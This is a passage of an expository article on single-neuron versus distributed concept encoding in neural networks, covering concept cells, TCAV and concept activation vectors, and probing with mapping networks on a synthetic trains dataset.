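# Single-Neuron and Distributed Encoding of Concepts: When a Few Neurons Are Enough to Change a Concept in a Neural Network

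## Neurons, directions and the different questions one can ask about a concept

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through layers of simple calculations. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a particular input. Nobody assigns meanings to these positions. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right, and what the neurons in between respond to is a by-product. So researchers who want to know whether an animal classifier uses stripes, or whether a language model detects that a text is in French, have to search for the concept in the activations.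 They sometimes find it in a single neuron and sometimes only in a pattern across hundreds.

The word "neuron" covers several kinds of component. In their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) call the neuron the smallest entity in a network that can represent a concept, and they include the units and filters of convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors across an image. In a language model, a neuron may be an activation inside a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block that processes each word separately, or one coordinate of the output of an attention head, the component that moves information between words.

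### A concept as a direction

The activations of a layer with $n$ neurons form a list $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Each input produces one such list, which is a point in the layer's activation space, a space with one axis per neuron.

To look for a concept in a network, researchers need to define it, and they usually do so with examples. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2025), in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, define a concept by collecting one set of inputs in which it is present and another in which it is absent. In most of their experiments, each set holds 200 computer-drawn pictures of trains, for example trains with and without a passenger car. This method takes little effort, but the sets may also differ in ways the researcher didn't intend. If every striped animal in the first set stands on grass and no plain animal in the second does, the examples could define either stripes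 or grass, even if the researcher meant only stripes.

The network's activations for the two sets form two clouds of points in activation space. A concept direction is a vector along which the clouds differ, and the simplest candidate points from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. A linear probe is a small classifier trained to distinguish the two sets. It computes $w \cdot a + b$, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and predicts "concept present" when the result is positive. Training sets the values of $w$ and $b$. The boundary between the two predictions is flat and perpendicular to $w$. When researchers use $w$ as the concept's direction, they call it a concept activation vector, or CAV.

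A two-neuron example shows how a concept's direction affects how well a single neuron can detect it. Suppose that pictures without stripes cluster around the point (0, 0) and pictures with stripes around (2, 0), with a normal spread (a standard deviation of 0.5) in every direction. The concept lies along the first neuron's axis, so a threshold of 1 on that neuron sorts about 98 per cent of the pictures correctly, and the second neuron is no use. If the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, the striped pictures cluster around (1.41, 1.41). The clusters are as far apart as before, and a probe that adds the two activations still sorts about 98 per cent correctly. But either neuron alone sorts only about 92 per cent correctly, because the clusters are 1.41 apart along its axis instead of 2.

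With two neurons the loss is small. But spreading the same distance evenly over $n$ neurons leaves the clouds only $2/\sqrt{n}$ apart on each axis. At $n = 100$, a single neuron sorts 58 per cent correctly, not much better than chance, while a probe on the whole layer still sorts 98 per cent correctly. Someone who inspected the neurons one at a time might well conclude that the layer contains no information about stripes.

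The rotated layer can also encode a second concept along the other diagonal. Suppose a mane shifts a picture's activations by (1.41, −1.41). A picture with both stripes and a mane then has activations (2.83, 0). The second neuron's activation is zero, as it is for a picture with neither, so it is not enough on its own to determine whether a picture has stripes. The sum of the two activations is enough, because it is 2.83 with stripes and 0 without them, whether or not there is a mane.

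Neuroscience supplies the names for these arrangements. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, call a code local if there are single neurons whose activity above some threshold indicates one particular entity and nothing else. In a distributed code one needs measurements from several or many neurons to tell whether the entity is present. Stripes have a local encoding in the first version of the layer and, once manes come in, a distributed encoding in the rotated one. Sparse encoding lies between the two: only a small share of the neurons responds to any given concept, but each of those neurons may respond to other concepts as well. (Magyar and Collins also speak of the sparsity of a single neuron, the fraction of stimuli to which it responds.)

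Some artificial networks are designed to encode concepts locally. Lee and colleagues describe concept bottleneck models, in which one layer has a separate neuron for each concept and training uses labels for those concepts. In an ordinary network, researchers have to find out how concepts are encoded.

### Concept cells in the brain

The idea of one neuron per concept began as a joke. In 1969 the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT about a fictional Russian neurosurgeon, Akakhi Akakhevich, who located and removed the brain cells that encoded a patient's memory of his mother. In Barwich's retelling in *The Value of Failure in Science* (2019), the patient still understood what a mother was but had lost every association with his own, and the surgeon went on to study "grandmother cells". The term came to mean a neuron that encodes one complex thing, which textbooks still discuss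 as a hypothetical. Akakhevich's operation has a reversible counterpart in artificial networks called ablation, in which researchers replace a neuron's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and see which outputs change.

Recordings from human brains made the idea look less absurd. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, the region around the hippocampus, so that doctors could locate their seizures. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures and then, in later sessions, three to eight different views of whatever had produced a response. The electrodes picked up 993 units (a unit is either one cell or a few that the electrode cannot tell apart). Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and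 51 responded to different views of the same person, building, animal or object. Among 87 pictures, one unit fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and for almost nothing else. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and the letters of her name. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells.

A single threshold on the Aniston unit's response separated her seven photographs from the rest of the 87 pictures without error, so the unit was a perfect one-neuron probe on that set. Quian Quiroga and colleagues still declined to conclude that the patient's concept of Jennifer Aniston sat in that cell, for three reasons. Some of the units responded to more than one person or object. The sessions could explore only a tiny part of everything a patient might recognise. And the researchers had found matching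 pictures suspiciously fast, which suggests that each cell responds to more than one class of images.

A rough calculation shows how strong that last reason is. In Discover (2009), Carl Zimmer reported the team's estimate that about 0.1 per cent of the neurons in the medial temporal lobe, or about a million cells, respond to any given image, and that each neuron may respond to a few dozen images. That implies the region has about a billion neurons. A session with 47 units and 94 pictures tests roughly 4,400 pairings of unit and picture. If exactly one cell responded to each picture, the chance of finding a match in a session would be a few in a million, but the researchers found dozens of responsive units. The team later published a paper titled *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008), and Barwich points out that cells responsive to Aniston also responded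 to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

A more general difficulty, which also applies to artificial networks, is that recording from one cell cannot show whether other cells do the same job. *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2018) lists, among the properties of an idealised concept cell, selectivity (it reacts to a single concept) and invariance (it reacts to that concept in every form, picture or word). Both describe how one cell responds to many inputs, and a cell could have both whether or not others share its role.

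Selectivity alone is hard to establish. Magyar and Collins argue that a direct test would have to present a large fraction of all the concepts the patient knows, which is not feasible in a hospital room. Their statistical fit to later recordings from the hippocampus suggests two populations of cells: about 7 per cent respond to 2.6 per cent of stimuli, and the other 93 per cent respond to only about 0.1 per cent. Most cells in the larger group will not respond to any of a hundred pictures, so the published examples come from a very unrepresentative minority. The most recent recordings have the same problem. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) tracked 1,415 units in 17 patients, found 339 that responded to some picture, and set aside 25 that responded to more than one. Of the remaining 314, they counted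 as concept cells the 86 that also responded to the written name. Each of these cells has exactly one preferred concept because the selection rule required it, so this is not evidence that the cell would ignore pictures the patient was never shown. Niediek and colleagues add that any of the units that did not respond might have qualified if its concept had been shown.

Selective cells and distributed patterns are also found in the same tissue. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) recorded 4,917 units from the medial temporal lobes of 25 patients. Classifiers using the whole population's activity could recognise the category of pictures they had not seen in training. Finding an Aniston cell is no reason to expect a cell for "animal" or "food".

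### Four questions

Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, on as many inputs as they like, and can overwrite its activations. This lets them ask four questions about a concept that are easy to confuse: whether the output responds to it, whether it can be read from the activations, which neurons carry it, and which neurons are enough to change it.

Probes test whether a concept can be read from a layer's activations, but a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. Similarly, a layer may contain information about stripes that no later layer uses, in which case the output does not respond to stripes,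 however accurate the probe is. A linear probe can also miss a concept if no flat boundary separates the activations for inputs with the concept from those without it, even though later, nonlinear layers may depend on that concept.

The neurons that carry a concept can be identified by comparing activations. A neuron counts as a concept neuron if its activations differ clearly between inputs with the concept and inputs without it. This comparison only involves reading each neuron's activations, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed those neurons. Magyar and Collins raise a version of this worry about the brain. A cell that fires whenever a certain person appears might belong to the memory of an episode involving that person rather than to the representation of the person.

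Changing a concept requires intervention, and adding a concept and removing one are separate questions. A set of neurons is sufficient to add a concept if, on inputs that lack it, setting those neurons to the values they take when the concept is present produces the correct output for an input that has the concept. The input stays the same, and other neurons change only as a consequence of the intervention. A set is necessary to keep a concept if, on inputs that have it, ablating those neurons, or setting them to the values they take when the concept is absent, removes the concept's effect on the output.

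Suppose two neurons both switch on for striped pictures, and the output is "zebra" if at least one of them is on. Switching on either neuron turns a plain horse into a "zebra", so each is sufficient to add the concept. Neither is necessary to keep it, because if one is switched off in a picture of a real zebra, the other is still on; removing the concept requires switching off both. Now suppose the output is "zebra" only if both neurons are on. Then each neuron is necessary, but neither is sufficient alone. The two neurons have the same activations in both networks, and only the way the next layer combines them differs, so no probe on this layer could tell the networks apart.

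Showing that a neuron has some causal effect doesn't help either. Millière and Buckner adopt an account of causation from the philosophy of science in which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probabilities, while everything else stays fixed. Both neurons meet this condition in both networks.

In the rotated layer from earlier, the encoding is distributed, so changing one neuron affects both concepts. If we take a picture with neither stripes nor a mane and set the first neuron to 1.41, its usual value for striped pictures, the point moves from (0, 0) to (1.41, 0). That is halfway to the striped cloud along the stripes diagonal, on the boundary where a probe could classify it either way, and it is also halfway towards having a mane.

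In real networks, sufficiency and necessity come in degrees, and researchers report the share of inputs on which the output changes as it should. A neuron just before the output may be sufficient to produce the label "zebra" while having nothing to do with stripes. A fair test must therefore include inputs on which adding the concept should not change the output. For example, adding stripes to a sofa should not make the network label it a zebra. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite overwrite selected neurons with values typical of the concept's presence or absence, which they call injecting the concept. They test this method both on trains for which the output should change and on trains for which it should not.

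They also distinguish their task from testing whether a model is sensitive to a concept. For that test, they write, "only some neurons might be sufficient", whereas they want to find all the sensitive neurons in order to manipulate them. This distinction is sound, because one informative neuron is enough to show sensitivity, but someone who wants to change the concept has to consider every neuron left out, since each still holds the value that fits the original input. In their experiments, selecting too few neurons left the output unchanged, and selecting too many also gave worse results because it overwrote neurons unrelated to the concept. Still, "all" overstates what the method finds. It ranks neurons by how well their activations separate the two example sets, then lowers the selection threshold until adding 15 more neurons brings no improvement on a small validation set. This produces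 a set that is sufficient to change the concept, but other neurons may also carry the concept without being needed.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite blur two of the four questions when they name TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) and mapping networks together as methods for finding out whether a model is sensitive to a concept. TCAV measures the effect on the output, by taking the derivative of a class score as the activations move along the CAV. A mapping network is a small probe network that receives the activations and predicts whether the concept is present, so its accuracy measures only whether the concept can be read from them. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite describe mapping networks as probes a few pages later. Lee and colleagues also compare CAVs with probes, and take the main difference to be the classifier, which is linear and binary for a CAV and multiclass for a probe. The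 difference in what the methods measure matters more, as the two-neuron layer shows. If stripes were again on the first neuron's axis and the class score depended on the second neuron alone, a mapping network would detect stripes with about 98 per cent accuracy, but the derivative along the stripes direction would be zero.

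## What TCAV measures: sensitivity along a concept direction

TCAV tests whether a classifier's output responds to a concept, without singling out any neuron. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed it for already trained networks, which need no modification. An analyst can test any concept she can find example pictures of, even if it was not among the training labels.

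### From example pictures to a score

Suppose the analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to the label "zebra". She collects pictures of striped things (30 per concept were enough for one experiment) and a set of random pictures, chooses a layer, and records its activations for both sets. In a convolutional network, these activations form a grid with several channels at each position of the image. TCAV flattens the grid into one list, so in this section "neuron" means one channel at one position.

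She then trains a linear classifier on the two sets and takes its CAV, $v$, which points toward the striped side and is scaled to length 1.

The next step brings in the rest of the network. Let $h(a)$ be the score that the later layers compute for "zebra" from the activations $a$, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. For each picture, the conceptual sensitivity $S$ is the rate at which this score changes as the activations start to move along the CAV:

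$$S = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(a + \epsilon v) - h(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(a) \cdot v$$

Each entry of the gradient $\nabla h(a)$ is the rate at which the score changes when only one neuron's activation changes. The dot product $S$ multiplies each entry by the matching entry of $v$ and adds the results, which gives the rate of change when all the activations change together in the proportions set by $v$. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S$ is above zero.

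Suppose a layer has two neurons, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, and four zebra pictures have gradients (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1) and (−2, 1). The first picture has $S = 1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. The other three have $S$ values of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4. Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

A linear classifier will produce a CAV from any two sets of pictures, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a fresh set of random pictures for each run. They use a two-sided t-test to compare the scores with 0.5, which they treat as no consistent influence, and discard concepts whose scores don't differ significantly from it. They also halve the significance threshold, a Bonferroni correction for testing two hypotheses. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the scores with the average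 score of CAVs trained only on random pictures. This baseline is safer because pictures with $S$ exactly zero don't count as positive, so they can pull even a meaningless CAV's average below 0.5.

Repetition only averages out chance features of the random pictures. If the striped pictures also share something else, such as grass, all 500 CAVs will pick it up, and their scores may still agree closely enough to pass the test.

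CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, point in similar directions because both separate pictures of hair from random pictures. For such cases, Kim and colleagues train a relative CAV, which separates one concept's examples from another's. A relative CAV for stripes, for example, uses dotted and meshed textures as the negative set. In a later review, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) note that relative CAVs are most useful for finding which of several concepts matters most, rather than whether a concept matters at all.

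### What the first experiments found

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Red was important for classifying fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. For "dumbbell", arms mattered more than the other concepts they tried. This fits an earlier finding that an image generated to activate the dumbbell neuron showed an arm holding the weight. The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron". In one layer, the dotted concept got a high score for zebras, but the score failed the significance test.

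Most of these results are unsurprising, so they are weak evidence that the method works. For a better check, Kim and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each on a different version of the dataset. In one version the caption always matched the picture. In the other three, a random word replaced the caption in a fixed share of the pictures, up to all of them. They then tested each network on pictures without captions. The more its accuracy dropped, the more the network had relied on the caption rather than the image.

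All four networks relied mainly on the image to recognise cabs, and the TCAV score for the image concept was high in each. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the image as the captions became less reliable, and the score rose too. This is good evidence that TCAV can show which of two concepts a network uses, at least when the two are as easy to separate as a photograph and a printed word.

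The same experiment compared TCAV with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the output. Fifty people used the maps to judge whether the image or the caption mattered more. They were right 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Yeh and colleagues later wrote that people almost always chose correctly when given TCAV scores, but the original paper describes trials with saliency maps only.

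Kim and colleagues also tested a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease, from level 0 to level 4. At level 4, the features that doctors use for diagnosis had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant feature had a low one. At level 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2 also scored fairly high, and the network often misgraded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor who advised the team said she would like to tell the model to give that feature less weight at level 1. TCAV had revealed a plausible cause of the mistake but did not identify which neurons to adjust.

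### Why the score cannot tell one neuron from many

TCAV can't supply such a list because its score stays the same when the concept moves to different neurons. If we insert a rotation $R$ directly after the layer and the reverse rotation directly before the next one, the network gives the same output for every input. But the activations between the two rotations are now $a' = Ra$, so each neuron there is a mixture of the old ones.

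The later layers now compute $h'(a') = h(R^{-1}a')$. By the chain rule, and because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose, the new gradient is $R\,\nabla h(a)$. The clouds of striped and random pictures have turned by $R$ too, and so has the boundary between them, which makes the new CAV $Rv$. The sensitivity is therefore

$$S' = (R\,\nabla h) \cdot (Rv) = \nabla h \cdot v = S$$

since turning two vectors by the same rotation changes neither their lengths nor the angle between them.

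For the four zebra pictures, take the rotation that turns the CAV from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0):

| Picture | Gradient in the original layer | Gradient in the rotated layer | $S$ in both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.2 |
| 4 | (−2, 1) | (−0.4, 2.2) | −0.4 |

Moving along the CAV changes both neurons in the original layer but only the first in the rotated layer, yet the TCAV score is 0.75 in both. In a layer with thousands of neurons, one rotation could put the whole CAV on a single neuron and another could spread it evenly over all of them, again without changing any picture's sensitivity. So a high score is no evidence of whether few or many neurons carry the concept.

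The entries of the CAV change with the rotation, but they don't reliably identify the important neurons, because a classifier's weights don't reliably show where a concept is encoded.

The argument requires that training the classifier on rotated activations gives the old CAV, rotated. This depends on how training penalises large weights. With an L2 penalty, training minimises the prediction error plus a multiple of the sum of the squared weights. The rotated weights make the same predictions on the rotated activations and have the same sum of squares, so they are still the best solution. An L1 penalty uses the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1.4 for (0.6, 0.8) but 1 for (1, 0), even though one vector is a rotation of the other. The penalty then depends on the direction's angles to the neuron axes, so training on the rotated layer can settle on a different direction and produce different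 sensitivities.

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) states that TCAV by default fits a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, so the assumption normally holds. It also holds when the CAV is simply the difference between the average activations of the two sets. But *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) lists the LASSO, a regression with an L1 penalty, as a possible classifier, and with that choice the score may depend on the neuron axes. Rescaling each neuron's activations to the same spread before training has a similar effect. Even when the score depends on the axes, it doesn't measure how many neurons are involved.

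### A very small step, and only its sign

Changing a concept usually means moving activations a long way, for instance from values typical of plain horses to values typical of zebras. $S$ describes only the start of such a move. Suppose the zebra score rises by 1 for each unit along the CAV up to position 1, then falls by 1 for each further unit. A picture at position 0.5 has a zebra score of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 1. If every zebra picture lies below position 1, the TCAV score is 1, the maximum. But moving the picture two units along the CAV, from 0.5 to 2.5, lowers its zebra score from 0.5 to −0.5.

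The TCAV score can also be 0 even though a large enough step would raise the zebra score a great deal. This happens when the zebra score is flat up to some threshold and rises steeply after it, and all the pictures are below the threshold, where the sensitivity is zero.

TCAV also discards the size of the sensitivity. If one concept has $S = 0.001$ for all 100 pictures of a class, and another has $S = 5$ for 60 of them and −0.01 for the rest, the first gets a TCAV score of 1 and the second 0.6, although the second has more influence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a measure could account for magnitude. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) does so by averaging $S$ over the pictures of a class.

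TCAV takes its derivatives on pictures that belong to the class, and zebras already have stripes. It therefore shows whether slightly more of the stripes direction would raise the zebra score of a zebra picture. It doesn't show whether adding stripes to a horse would make the network classify it as a zebra, because the horse's activations lie elsewhere and the gradient there may be different.

A positive score also doesn't mean that the concept accounts for the prediction. Yeh and colleagues consider TCAV limited because it shows only whether a concept is related to the output, and the analyst may not have thought to test the concept that matters most. They propose measuring how much of the network's accuracy another model can recover from a set of concepts alone. In their example, a model's output is 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Someone who knows all the inputs can predict the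 output perfectly, but can only guess if one is missing. A set of concepts may therefore lose all its explanatory value when a single concept is missing.

### Why scores vary between runs

The random pictures differ from run to run, so the CAV does too. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures. Experiments with images, tables, text, and combined images and text agreed with this result. For each value of $N$ between 10 and 300, they trained 50 CAVs and repeated the process ten times. The variance of a single picture's sensitivity falls at the same rate.

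In most of the settings tested, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as the CAV became more precise. The paper attributes this mainly to borderline pictures, whose true sensitivity is close to zero. If a picture's true sensitivity is exactly zero, even a tiny error in the CAV makes the estimate positive or negative, so the picture counts as positive about half the time. Many borderline pictures may also change sign together, because they all depend on the same CAV. An analyst could get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and draw opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters.

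Wenkmann and Garreau advise getting a stable score by dividing the random pictures among several runs and averaging the results, which reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs. Changing a model's activations requires a stable direction, and for that they advise computing a single CAV from as many pictures as possible, using the difference of averages.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute the advice to divide the examples into batches. Suppose a picture's true sensitivity is positive and twice as large as the typical error of a CAV trained on all the examples. That CAV will get the sign right about 98 per cent of the time. Dividing the examples into four batches doubles the typical error, so each batch's CAV gets the sign right only 84 per cent of the time. Averaging over the batches makes the TCAV score more repeatable but also pulls it towards 0.5.

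They propose to replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth one. Each picture contributes $\Phi(S/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of $S$ due to errors in the CAV, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. Under their assumptions, this contribution is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. If $\tau$ were 0.4 for each of the four zebra pictures, they would contribute 0.93, 0.98, 0.69 and 0.16, and the score would be 0.69 instead of 0.75. They calculate that a gentler version of the same curve gives the same average as the multi-run method with about a third less variance.

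The two recommendations are compatible because they concern different scores. Wenkmann and Garreau compare ways of using the original score, which gives more stable results over several runs. Schnoor and colleagues change the score, but the new one still doesn't measure how much a concept matters, because a tiny sensitivity counts as nearly 1 if the CAV is precise enough.

### What a CAV picks up besides its concept

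A CAV can be stable and still point in a misleading direction. Nicolson and colleagues used ImageNet photographs and Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes, to examine three ways this happens.

CAVs from different layers may not represent the same thing. Two CAVs are consistent if adding the earlier one to its layer's activations changes the later layer's activations in the same way as adding the later CAV directly. Nicolson and colleagues proved that this is possible only if the layers in between compute a linear function, or a linear function plus one that repeats each time its input shifts by the earlier CAV. Real networks are very unlikely to meet this condition. In a ResNet-50, another image classifier, CAVs for stripes from neighbouring layers were inconsistent, though less so than random CAVs.

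TCAV scores for the same concept and class can disagree between layers. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the shape classifiers were over 93 per cent accurate in every layer. Nicolson and colleagues rated agreement from 0, when the layers split evenly between positive and negative influence, to 1, when they all agree. Agreement averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on ImageNet. However, 23 per cent of concept-class pairs on Elements and 14 per cent on ImageNet scored 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the others. They recommend testing several layers, and a claim based on one layer should be taken as a claim about that layer only.

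A CAV may also mix its concept with others. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only red shapes. A network trained on it had CAVs for red and triangle that pointed in somewhat similar directions, and red got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", whose definition doesn't include colour. Nicolson and colleagues call this score misleading, because the network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly and so probably didn't use red. But the network could have used red without making mistakes, since everything red in this dataset is a triangle. If it treated red as extra evidence for a triangle, the score would be right.

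Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs without the outline of a microscope lens, and then looked for that artefact with CAVs. The CAV scores for the lens stayed high across nine sets of test photographs, in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94, although the network had never been trained on the artefact. If most photographs with the lens also show melanoma, the classifier that defines the CAV can separate photographs with the lens from those without it partly by melanoma, and moving along the resulting direction then raises the melanoma score.

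A network can respond to something that was absent from its training data, so a non-zero sensitivity to the lens is not an error in itself. But the score shouldn't depend on which test photographs the analyst uses. A second experiment used a printed timestamp that was absent from all the training data. With standard CAVs, the timestamp's share of the total importance ranged from 0.5 to 11 per cent depending on the set of photographs. Rane and colleagues' own method, which measures how much of a layer's variance each concept explains after accounting for the others, kept that share below 1 per cent. Their method addresses the correlations, but it does not directly replace TCAV because it measures variance in the activations instead of the derivative of a class score.

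A CAV can also encode where a concept appears in the image. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs on pictures with stripes only on the left or only on the right, and the large entries of each CAV fell on the matching side. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for stripes on the left got a high score, while the CAV for stripes on the right often scored no higher than a random CAV. An analyst whose examples all show the concept in the same place could therefore miss its effect elsewhere. Nicolson and colleagues also used this property to test whether a network treats a concept the same way wherever it appears. They don't think any of the three properties is a reason to give up CAVs, as long as analysts check for them by comparing the CAVs of related concepts and plotting the size of a CAV's entries across the image.

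The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for clinical features of skin lesions. With random photographs as the negative set, the classifiers were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate, where guessing gives 50. A boundary that inaccurate hardly defines a direction. Using photographs that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature raised accuracy to between 60 and 75 per cent. Classifiers for concepts unrelated to the disease, such as rulers and dark corners, reached 80 to 90 per cent.

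An attacker could exploit this dependence on examples. Brown and Kvinge showed that small changes to the concept pictures can make a relevant concept look irrelevant, or the reverse, without any change to the network. The attacker needs access to the pictures, so an analyst who collects her own and keeps them secure is much less exposed than one who downloads a shared set.

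## What mapping networks and sparse probes measure: whether a concept can be read

A probe needs only activations and labelled examples, whereas TCAV also needs the later layers of the network. Researchers can restrict a probe to a few neurons and measure how much accuracy it loses.

### Trains with known rules

Probes are hard to judge on photographs, because nobody knows exactly which concepts a photo classifier should have learned. *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies Towards Explainable AI* (De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2021) therefore uses drawings of trains that explicit rules divide into types. The full collection, described in *Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Krippahl and Leite, 2020), has 500,000 images of 152 by 152 pixels. Every image shows a locomotive and up to four wagons in front of a fragment of a photograph. A generator varies the wagons'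 length, walls, roofs, wheels and contents, tilts the train, and leaves out up to 10 per cent of its pixels as noise.

Each image comes with 39 yes-or-no labels, such as whether any wagon has an open roof. Some labels come straight from the generator and others follow from an ontology, a formal list of concepts and the logical rules that connect them. In this ontology, a passenger car is a wagon with a circle inside, a freight wagon holds other shapes, and a reinforced car has two walls on each side. There are three types of train:

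- Type A covers war trains, which have a reinforced car and a passenger car, and empty trains, in which every wagon is empty.
- Type B covers passenger trains, which have a long passenger car or at least two passenger cars, and long freight trains, which have at least two freight wagons and either two long wagons or three wagons of any length.
- Type C covers rural trains, which have an empty wagon, a loaded wagon and no long wagon, and mixed trains, which have an empty wagon, a freight wagon and a passenger car.

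De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained one convolutional network per type, here called networks A, B and C, on 25,000 images each. Each network gives a single yes-or-no answer and is right on about 99 per cent of 10,000 test images. They trained the networks using only the type labels, so if a probe can read "has a reinforced car" from network A, it is reading a concept the network was not directly taught.

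### What the mapping networks could read

A mapping network receives the activations that enter and leave the fully connected layers at the end of a main network, about 10,500 numbers per image. Here, "neuron" means one of those numbers. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tried two designs. One has a single unit and amounts to a linear probe. The other has three layers of 10, 5 and 1 units and can also learn curved boundaries. For each concept they used 800 images for training, 200 for validation and 1,000 for testing, half of them with the concept, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. They averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

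They expected a concept to be readable if it is relevant to the network's task, and they defined relevance through the ontology. Let $T$ be the ontology's rules and $F$ a list of simple facts. Concept $C_1$ is relevant to concept $C_2$ if there is some list $F$ for which, given a new individual $x$,

$$(T, F) \not\models C_2(x), \qquad (T, F \cup \{C_1(x)\}) \models C_2(x), \qquad (T, F \cup \{C_1(x)\}) \not\models \bot$$

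Here $\models$ means "logically implies" and $\bot$ is a contradiction. The formula means that the facts alone don't prove $C_2$, but adding $C_1$ does, without creating a contradiction. For example, knowing that a train is long doesn't prove that it is type B, but knowing that it is also a freight train does, so "freight train" is relevant to type B. No rule for the three types involves roofs, so "has an open roof" isn't relevant to any of them.

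This definition describes the rules, not the network. A network could reach 99 per cent accuracy by relying on something that tends to accompany a type, so whether the relevant concepts can be read from the network has to be tested.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested 11 concepts on all three networks. Relevant concepts were generally the easiest to read and irrelevant ones the hardest, and no mapping network could read "has an open roof". The best evidence comes from comparing the same concept across networks. "Has a reinforced car" was easier to read from network A, where it is relevant, than from the others, and "rural train" was easier to read from network C. Each comparison uses the same concept and probe designs, so the difference must come from what the main networks learned.

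There were exceptions in both directions. "Has a long wagon" is relevant to type B but was harder to read from network B. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute this to redundancy, since a network that has learned "long train" and "passenger train" doesn't need it. "Long train" is irrelevant to type C but was readable from network C, probably because most type C trains in the dataset are long. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known. Training a network on images in which only half of the type C trains are long would test the second one.

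For comparison, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also trained convolutional networks to recognise the same concepts directly from the images. The mapping networks were usually more accurate, especially with few examples. A main network computes its activations from the pixels, so it can't add information about the train, but it can rearrange that information so that a small classifier finds the concept easily. "Readable" therefore describes how easily a probe can extract a concept, which depends partly on the probe.

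De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also tested whether the mapping networks responded to the right part of the picture. They moved a grey square across 100 images and mapped how the outputs of 12 mapping networks changed with its position. One image showed a train with two long wagons, and the output for "has a long wagon" fell only when the square covered part of both wagons. Judging by eye, they could make sense of 94 per cent of the maps.

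### Searching for a smaller set of neurons

A probe with 10,500 inputs doesn't show where the concept is. The same paper therefore introduces Input Reduce, a procedure that searches for a small set of neurons from which a mapping network can still read the concept. It works backwards from the output:

1. Train a mapping network on all the neurons of the layer nearest the output.
2. Rank the neurons by their importance to that mapping network, remove the bottom 20 per cent, and train a new mapping network on the rest.
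3. Repeat this step, keeping a record of the set with the highest accuracy on the validation images. If two sets tie, keep the smaller one.
4. After about eight rounds without improvement, add the neurons of the preceding layer to the best set so far and start removing again.
5. Stop when a whole layer brings no improvement.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite ran it on the four most readable relevant concepts in each network:

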